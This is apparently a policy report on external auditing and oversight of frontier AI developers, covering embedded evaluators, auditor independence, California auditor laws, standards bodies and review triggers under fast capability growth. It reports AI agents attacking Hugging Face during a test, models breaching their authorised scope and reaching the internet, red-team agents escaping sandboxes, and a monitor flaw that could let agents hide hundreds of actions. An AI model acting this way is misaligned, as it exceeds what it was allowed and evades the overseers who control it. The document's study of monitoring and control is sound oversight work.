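Three people spent six days on site, or 18 working days in total, while the sample audit plan in the previous section allots 100 days to a single internal audit of cyber tests. The team had so much material that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, and it acknowledged that their judgement and reliability were much worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the work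 was "not exactly a complete study". That seems fair, but the team published within weeks of the attack and was open about its methods, so readers know how cautious to be.

In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. When a developer offers only a few weeks of access, reviewers may do more good by testing one important safeguard than by trying to explain a whole incident.

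### Evaluators inside the company

In a post on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside the companies, where they could watch models being developed and find problems that never appear in a finished product.

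The companies then had to agree on who controlled publication. Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had supported "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

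The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, but this would make staff less willing to speak frankly. They also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, but this would shrink an already small supply of experts.

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR by 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance. METR can object to redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. To limit leaks, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see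 the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has.

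OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Reviewer | Developer | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
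| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and try to defeat their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Judge whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower task than METR had proposed |
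| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might show that an alignment test is weak but never learn whether managers read the result before a release. OpenAI says the work supports its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord. That is plausible, since the assessors will examine some of its controls, but OpenAI still needs someone to audit its decisions.

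The assessors also have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages, which would show what staff tell one another. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer mentioned that managers had cut a test short, for example, Apollo would have to find the log or ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and readers could infer something from a reported refusal.

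OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. But the November agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised in September.

Evaluators need enough staff to make use of broad access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Auditors in every industry rely on samples, so a small team can still find serious faults. But it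 should list what it did not examine, or readers may assume it found nothing wrong there.

METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on the scale of assurance levels, because its access is broad but its team is small and comes from one organisation. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, though only on the question of whether models secretly work against the company. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1.

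### Who may audit, and who pays

The voluntary White House accord calls on developers to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify who qualifies. Companies have used this freedom to get some kind of outside review from research groups, a consultancy and a start-up that studies the inner workings of models.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for reviewers, disclosure of their conflicts of interest, and independent checks on their work. A firm that helped design a safeguard should not judge it, and a report should state which risks the reviewers left out. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain customers if accreditation became normal. Her argument about independence is still sound, and she accepts that experience in traditional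 auditing does not qualify someone to test a model.

A research group may be excellent at finding dangerous abilities but have little practice in tracing how a warning reached the board. Brundage and colleagues sensibly suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole review and hire specialists for the parts it cannot do. At Birch, an experienced assurance firm could lead the review and examine the release decision, while a technical group tested the model. At Rowan, the technical group might lead instead, because most of the company's risk lies in the model.

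The field is small, and ties between reviewers and developers are common. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is part of Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An unfavourable report could damage that partnership, which is worth more to Accenture than the review, though Accenture may still do honest work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

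METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked its findings would therefore have no fee to withhold, but it could still decline to invite METR back.

In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An audit firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. There may not be that many frontier developers looking for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on work outside frontier AI. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and think the field should make progress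 by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on developers.

Developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire an auditor for each of them. A company could then no longer replace its auditor for being critical, although it would still need some say in who saw its most sensitive secrets.

Technology can settle at least one of the disputes over secrecy. A developer that sees an evaluator's questions can train its model to answer them well. In a pilot with AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, Google let an outsider test a model using prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This protects the test, but the developer still decides which model to offer for testing.

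### California's rules for auditors

California has started to regulate external AI reviewers through two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the state from 1 January 2029. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors must state in each report the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and they must keep their records for at least ten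 years. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register.

These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, for instance, might disqualify it from a covered audit. But the law regulates auditors' honesty more closely than their ability to test a model. Accountants in good standing with the state automatically satisfy some of the requirements, even if they know nothing about cyber-attacks.

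SB 813 deals more directly with expertise by creating a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors who show the state that they can assess AI risks. Developers have some reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How much this protects developers depends on how courts interpret those words. If courts give a shallow audit much weight, developers will look for the cheapest auditor with the status.

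Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to start registering auditors in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing these organisations inside frontier developers and having them verify safety frameworks. Such measures would bring the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI closer to regulation.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state commission and state-written safety standards, but it still called a separate Californian framework premature. The industry has a point about timing, because there is no agreed way to audit a frontier model, and a certificate could make weak methods look respectable. But Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so auditors need some rules before then. The amendments also strengthened BSA's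 objection, since California will certify auditors without specifying how safe a company must be.

### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write some of the missing standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a joint body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

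李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in Chinese, gives the fullest public account of what the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would do. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of them think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to keep up.

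*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's own regulator. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can reject its rules. Without similar supervision of the new authority, the three companies would decide who may audit them, even though they are the largest customers for audits.

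Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises CAISI. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both advisers know the subject well, but Barnes could be advising on the accreditation of her own organisation, and Christiano on standards for a company he helps to oversee. The body would need firm rules about when advisers must step aside.

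Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first companies the body assesses. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Some critics fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. A standard based on monitoring customers, for example, would suit Google but be impossible for Rowan to meet.

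The body could help most by writing standard contracts for outside review that cover minimum access, redactions and the right to publish. OpenAI's four assessors each negotiated different terms, and smaller developers have even less guidance. The body's founders should let someone without a competing product handle accreditation and decide which rivals need review.

### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

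None of these reviewers can stop a release. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, is the best-known outside body whose decisions bind a technology company. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, recommend that AI developers create a similar body. They say it should control its own membership, apply standards that the company cannot change for its convenience, and be required to publish its reasons. They also say the company should have to respond publicly even to non-binding recommendations. They want members from many countries because AI can harm people everywhere. Yoshino and Lemos call the Oversight Board a work in progress, and as members they have an interest in its reputation.

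Much of this advice is good for any safety committee, but the board's decisions differ from decisions about frontier models. If Meta removes a post by mistake, the board can have it restored months later, but nobody can make a model's weights secret again once they are public. A body that hears appeals after the event would therefore be useless at Rowan, and one that had to approve every release in advance would need far more staff and technical knowledge than a panel that reviews posts.

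The board also has a standard that Meta did not write, international human rights law. No comparable standard specifies how much risk of an engineered pathogen is acceptable. Yoshino and Lemos would accept standards that a company writes and commits to in advance, which for an AI developer would mean its safety framework. The developer would then have to give up the right to weaken the framework while the body was considering a case, because otherwise it could win by changing the rules.

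An AI review board would find it harder to publish its reasons than Meta's Oversight Board does. Readers can look at a disputed post and decide whether the Oversight Board was right, but a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might help an attacker. The Oversight Board also has less power than its reputation suggests, since Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. An AI developer could copy that arrangement by letting outsiders make binding decisions on small matters but only advise on releases.

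The model fits disputes between developers and their reviewers much better. At present, if METR thought Anthropic had removed an important finding from a report, it could only complain in public without revealing the finding. A standing panel could read the passage in private and decide within ten days whether Anthropic must publish it. It could also rule on whether an evaluator may see a log or speak to an engineer. Brundage and colleagues likewise want independent mediation for disputes over access. The panel would not have to test a model, and obeying its rulings would usually burden the developer much less than delaying a launch. Birch and Rowan could share a panel, since neither is likely to have enough disputes to need its own.

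## Oversight when capabilities change quickly

Directors, auditors and outside reviewers mostly work on fixed schedules. A safety committee may meet every quarter, and an auditor may come once a year. Even if a developer chooses these bodies well for its January models, by October they may be checking the wrong things, or checking them too late.

### How much can change between reviews

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

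2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, the measure grows about 1.7 times between quarterly meetings and 8 times between annual audits. One measure that has recently grown at roughly this rate is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.7 months for cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Nobody knows whether that will continue, so it helps to see what other rates would mean:

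| The measure doubles every | Growth in a month | In a quarter | In half a year | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

Slow reporting makes this worse. If a committee meets every quarter and reads test results that are a month old, those results will be four months old by the next meeting, and the measure will have doubled.

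Suppose auditors visit Birch, the invented company with the dangerous cyber model, on 1 January, when its best model can complete two-hour tasks. Birch has decided that a model becomes dangerous at ten hours, because a serious attack on a hospital would take a skilled person about that long. If the task length doubles every four months, the model will be able to complete 9.5-hour tasks when the committee meets on 1 October, and it will cross the threshold about nine days later. By the committee's next meeting, in January, it will be able to complete 16-hour tasks. Birch will have run a model above its own threshold for almost three months, although nobody skipped a meeting or hid a result.

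An eightfold rise in this measure does not make Birch eight times as dangerous. In the example, going from two hours to nine adds little risk of a hospital attack, while the next hour adds a great deal. Real thresholds are less sharp, and capabilities tend to jump with each new model. The danger also depends on how the company stores the model, who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

Risk also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI's Astra is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI gave both models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned tasks, Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's own evidence therefore suggests that capability rose while one source of risk fell. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, however, did not reliably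 stay within its authorised scope, so one good result is weak evidence about a model's successor.

Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of whether it could write working attacks for known flaws, so that test cannot measure any further improvement in later models. Because OpenAI was also concerned that material from the test had contaminated the results, it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Evaluators therefore have to review their tests as often as they review the models.

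### OpenAI from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI had the clearest experience of this problem in 2026. The company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

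OpenAI was ready for its models to reach the High threshold in cyber-security, but it had much less time to prepare for the next threshold, Critical. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, two months before it first treated one as High in cyber-security. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, mainly from tests run over the previous few days. It was already rebuilding its defences because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

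| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High in cyber-security |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and promised to change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical |
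| 3 September | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| 20 September | Began a wider pause after a model in training gained limited access to the internet |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra and called for safety documents before large training runs continue |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 18 November | Described its new safeguards and the review required at each stage |

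A committee that met on 1 July and 1 October would have missed almost everything between the first warning about Astra and the end of the second pause. OpenAI released Astra, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after confirming the Critical classification. Directors who first heard of the danger on 1 September would have had one full day to examine the evidence before the release, compared with almost four weeks if they had heard on 7 August.

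OpenAI had also designed its controls for an earlier level of risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. After July it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and from 7 August to every use of Astra with tools. An auditor checking the old arrangement in the spring could have found that it worked exactly as OpenAI intended.

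The two pauses differed in scope. The first covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The second covered training and testing of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, during which OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from closed test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. These findings are a good reason to stop work occasionally, since the company found the weaknesses only by looking for them.

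OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A brief outside check before each restart would have lengthened the pauses a little and given directors a source of information other than the managers.

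The framework has changed more slowly than OpenAI's practice. OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the document, and in late September it was still working on a framework for its new safety documents. Its November account goes well beyond the 2025 text. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. It relies more on alignment once employees and customers use the model.

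These rules are stricter, but a company can abandon a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in its framework. An auditor who checked OpenAI against only the 2025 framework could give it a clean report even if it had dropped the new safeguards. A developer that changes its practice this quickly should publish dated interim rules, approved by the board safety committee, so that auditors can check it against current rules.

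### When a revised framework is a weaker one

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had promised a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

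A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the public may face the same dangerous capabilities a few months later from a company that takes fewer precautions. OpenAI makes a related complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

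A promise with this condition may almost never apply. Anthropic itself says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If a few months is not a significant lead, the company is free to continue in most of the situations where a pause would matter. Every rival can use the same reasoning, in which case none of them would pause.

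Anthropic has since been more cautious than the new condition requires. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

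So Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping the promise. But a firm commitment is most useful when managers would rather break it, and the November delay does not show what Anthropic would do in that situation. Its shareholders, who have been able to trade its stock only since 19 November, may become less patient if a later delay coincides with a rival's success.

One way to judge a revision is to apply the old and new versions of the framework to the same model and test results. If the old version would have stopped the company and the new one lets it continue, the revision weakens the framework, unless new evidence shows that the old rule was stopping harmless work. Competition may make a company want a weaker rule, but it is not evidence about the danger. By this test, Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February, even if its risk reports made the company easier to scrutinise.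 OpenAI's changes in August were mostly adaptation, since they extended monitoring to more activities and allowed nothing that the framework had prohibited.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. It removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said it would deal with this risk through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may be adequate, but a large increase in a model's persuasiveness no longer triggers the framework's reviews.

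The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score safety frameworks could help outsiders compare versions of a company's framework. Outsiders should compare scores on individual criteria as well as the total, because a company could raise its total by adding several minor promises while deleting the only one that would have stopped a release.

A change to safety rules made a year before any model comes near a threshold is easier to trust than one made the week after a bad test result. A high-risk developer could let stricter rules take effect at once, but delay looser ones for 90 days and not apply them to models already in training. If the old rule was mistaken, the company would lose some time, but its safety committee could grant an exception and publish the reason.

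### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank regulators have already seen a company outgrow the rules that fitted it. American banking law tailors supervision to a bank's size, and a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules loosened requirements for many banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and it failed in March 2023.

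The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had grown faster than its managers and supervisors adapted. The bank moved into a stricter regulatory category in 2021, but the new requirements took effect gradually. Its first Federal Reserve stress test would have been in 2024, a year after it failed. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds.

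The review also estimated that, under the requirements in force before the rules were loosened, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. Barr concluded that tailoring, together with less assertive supervision, had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. Yet he put the bank's directors and managers first among those at fault. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but moved too slowly. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

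Defenders of tailoring disputed Barr's conclusion. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's post when the central bank wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they had caused the failure. Michelle Bowman, another governor, objected that one member of the board had directed the review without the others, and she blamed poor management and supervision more than the rules. Banking groups pointed out that the stress tests of those years assumed falling interest rates, so the bank might have passed one. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, so a somewhat larger stock of liquid assets would probably not have saved the bank.

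These are good replies to the claim that tailoring caused the collapse, but they don't solve the problem of timing. The bank's assets doubled about every 15 months, and even that was too fast for a system that phased in stricter supervision over several years. A capability that doubles every four months would quadruple in eight months, about as long as the bank went without a risk officer.

The American state laws on frontier AI have a similar delay because they count revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rises sharply in January keeps its lighter duties until the following January. Banks know their size every day, whereas a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only when somebody runs the right test.

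### Triggers

A trigger starts a review when something happens, whatever the date. It should go off early enough for the reviewers to finish before the model becomes dangerous. If they need L months and the capability doubles every d months, the trigger belongs at

threshold × 2^(−L/d)

A developer should set its trigger below its threshold to leave time to prepare. Birch's threshold is ten hours. If hiring an evaluator and testing the model takes ten weeks, the trigger should be about two-thirds of that threshold, or 6.7 hours. If preparation takes four months, the trigger should be five hours.

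Low triggers produce false alarms. Some models that reach five hours will never come near ten, and each needless review takes evaluators away from a company that needs them. For Birch, needless reviews are less harmful than a false sense of safety. But Cedar, whose weak model answers accounting questions, should start with an inexpensive check, such as a two-day automated test, before it commissions a longer review.

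Developers also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI wants to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of tracking general progress, so it may change before anyone thinks to test for a particular danger. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Changes in perplexity might be a useful reason to run better tests, but perplexity should not determine which oversight a company gets.

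Capability scores should not be the only trigger for a review. A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable if the company gives it a new tool or lets more people use it. An incident should also trigger a review, as should a vacancy for risk officer or chief audit executive. Developers can avoid a capability trigger by not testing, so a missed test should trigger a review too.

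### Authority to stop work between meetings

A review that starts promptly is of little use if work continues until the next committee meeting. OpenAI has given its staff some of the authority they need to pause work sooner. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is sensible because people under pressure to finish a training run can usually think of an innocent explanation.

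The company has also made it faster to stop its models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the shared computing infrastructure, so research teams don't have to build their own and can't leave it out. Someone still has to give the order. If the research team thinks an alarm is false and the security team disagrees, the pause should stand until someone outside the project has decided.

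False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose Birch's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitors catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one harmless task in a thousand. Staff would receive about 109 alarms a day, 100 of them false, and would probably start dismissing them. If the monitors wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand, there would be about ten false alarms for nine real ones. With less accurate monitors than that, Birch may be unable to keep following an order to stop everything within half an hour.

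Astra's safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cyber-security. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may get a chance to review the flagged action, but for software connected directly to the model the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains. An unnecessary stop could harm a hospital or a security team that depends on a long task, so such customers need a quick way to appeal.

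Longer pauses should need approval from more senior people. An engineer on duty should be able to stop a run for a day, and the committee chair should be able to extend the pause until the committee can meet. Restarting after a serious breach should need the agreement of someone who does not manage the project. Stopping should need fewer people's approval than restarting because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

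How much a developer loses by stopping also depends on what rivals do. Amodei proposes letting regulators block training, internal use or commercial release when the risk is unacceptable, which would apply the same limits to every developer. However, a regulator's mistake could affect the whole industry, and the regulator would need technical staff who could decide within days. Until regulators have this power, a developer's own committee has to be willing to accept some competitive loss.

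### Continuous auditing and fixed dates

Continuous monitoring helps developers discover problems sooner, but it is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. If Birch spent $500 million a year on that computing, monitoring would cost $100 million, about thirty times as much as its internal audit programme. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that such costs will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. That is possible, but the 20 per cent applies only to the computing being monitored, and a small developer uses less of it. The fixed cost of building the monitoring system may be a larger barrier.

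A company's own monitoring is a control, so auditors still have to check that it works. The weakness METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI shows why, since a monitoring system that misses hundreds of actions would still produce reassuring reports. Continuous auditing would add regular attempts to fool the monitors, automatic checks that nobody had switched them off, and samples of the raw logs for an auditor to read. This costs far less than the monitoring itself, but auditors who work beside the same engineers every day may gradually stop challenging them. Replacing some of the auditors every year or two would help, though it would mean losing people who know the systems.

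Rowan, the start-up that plans to publish its weights, would get much less from either, because it cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

Reviews on fixed dates are useful because they happen even if nobody notices a change. OpenAI formally assesses its legal compliance framework at least once a year, and under European rules it reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold in six months, so keeping the reports current would depend mainly on these event-based revisions.

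Anthropic has added a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at developing later ones. Amodei means this as a "speed limit" on AI systems that help to improve their successors. A capability that doubled every four months would grow only about 8 per cent in two weeks. The delay itself therefore changes little, and its value depends on how people use the time. Two weeks is enough for a good set of internal tests but short for a thorough outside evaluation, which usually takes at least a few weeks. The company could let outside evaluators ask for an extension.

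Frequent reviews also take safety staff away from their work. A one-page monthly update, with a full review only every quarter or after a trigger, would limit the time they lose.

### Entering the stricter category early

The remaining option is to impose the stricter regime before anyone has proved the model needs it. OpenAI did this on 7 August, when it applied tighter controls to Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. It had taken similar precautions over biology in June 2025. A company can do this more easily than a regulator because its framework does not depend on the law's computing-power thresholds.

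In the earlier break-even example, the stricter design was worth its cost once the chance that a developer was high-risk exceeded 5 per cent. Adopting it four months early adds a third of its yearly cost and averts a third of the harm it would avert in a year, so the break-even chance is still 5 per cent. When capabilities grow quickly, the chance that a developer is high-risk may pass 5 per cent months before a test can confirm the danger.

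Early entry is harder to justify when it means stopping a valuable project. If a precautionary pause raised the yearly cost from $5 million to $50 million, the break-even chance would rise to 50 per cent. It is therefore better to start with cheap measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and monitoring more closely, and to pause only the work that cannot meet the new conditions. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra, although it paused a lot of work because its research environment was not ready. A developer that builds the stricter controls in advance will have to pause less work.

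Early entry into a stricter category may also tempt a company's managers to run fewer tests or to call a worrying result uncertain, because such a result would bring stricter duties. An outside evaluator should therefore run some of the tests on a schedule that the developer cannot change, and an uncertain result near a threshold should put the developer in the stricter category.

Making the stricter category harder to leave than to enter would help keep companies from switching categories with every new test, hiring auditors in spring and dismissing them in autumn. One credible warning could put Birch in the stricter category, but it would need two clean outside tests at least six months apart to leave. Birch would sometimes pay for oversight it no longer needed, but its auditors would stay long enough to learn how the company works. Rowan would need a different rule because later tests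 cannot undo the publication of its model's weights. If a test leaves real doubt about the model, Rowan should keep the weights private until another test resolves it.
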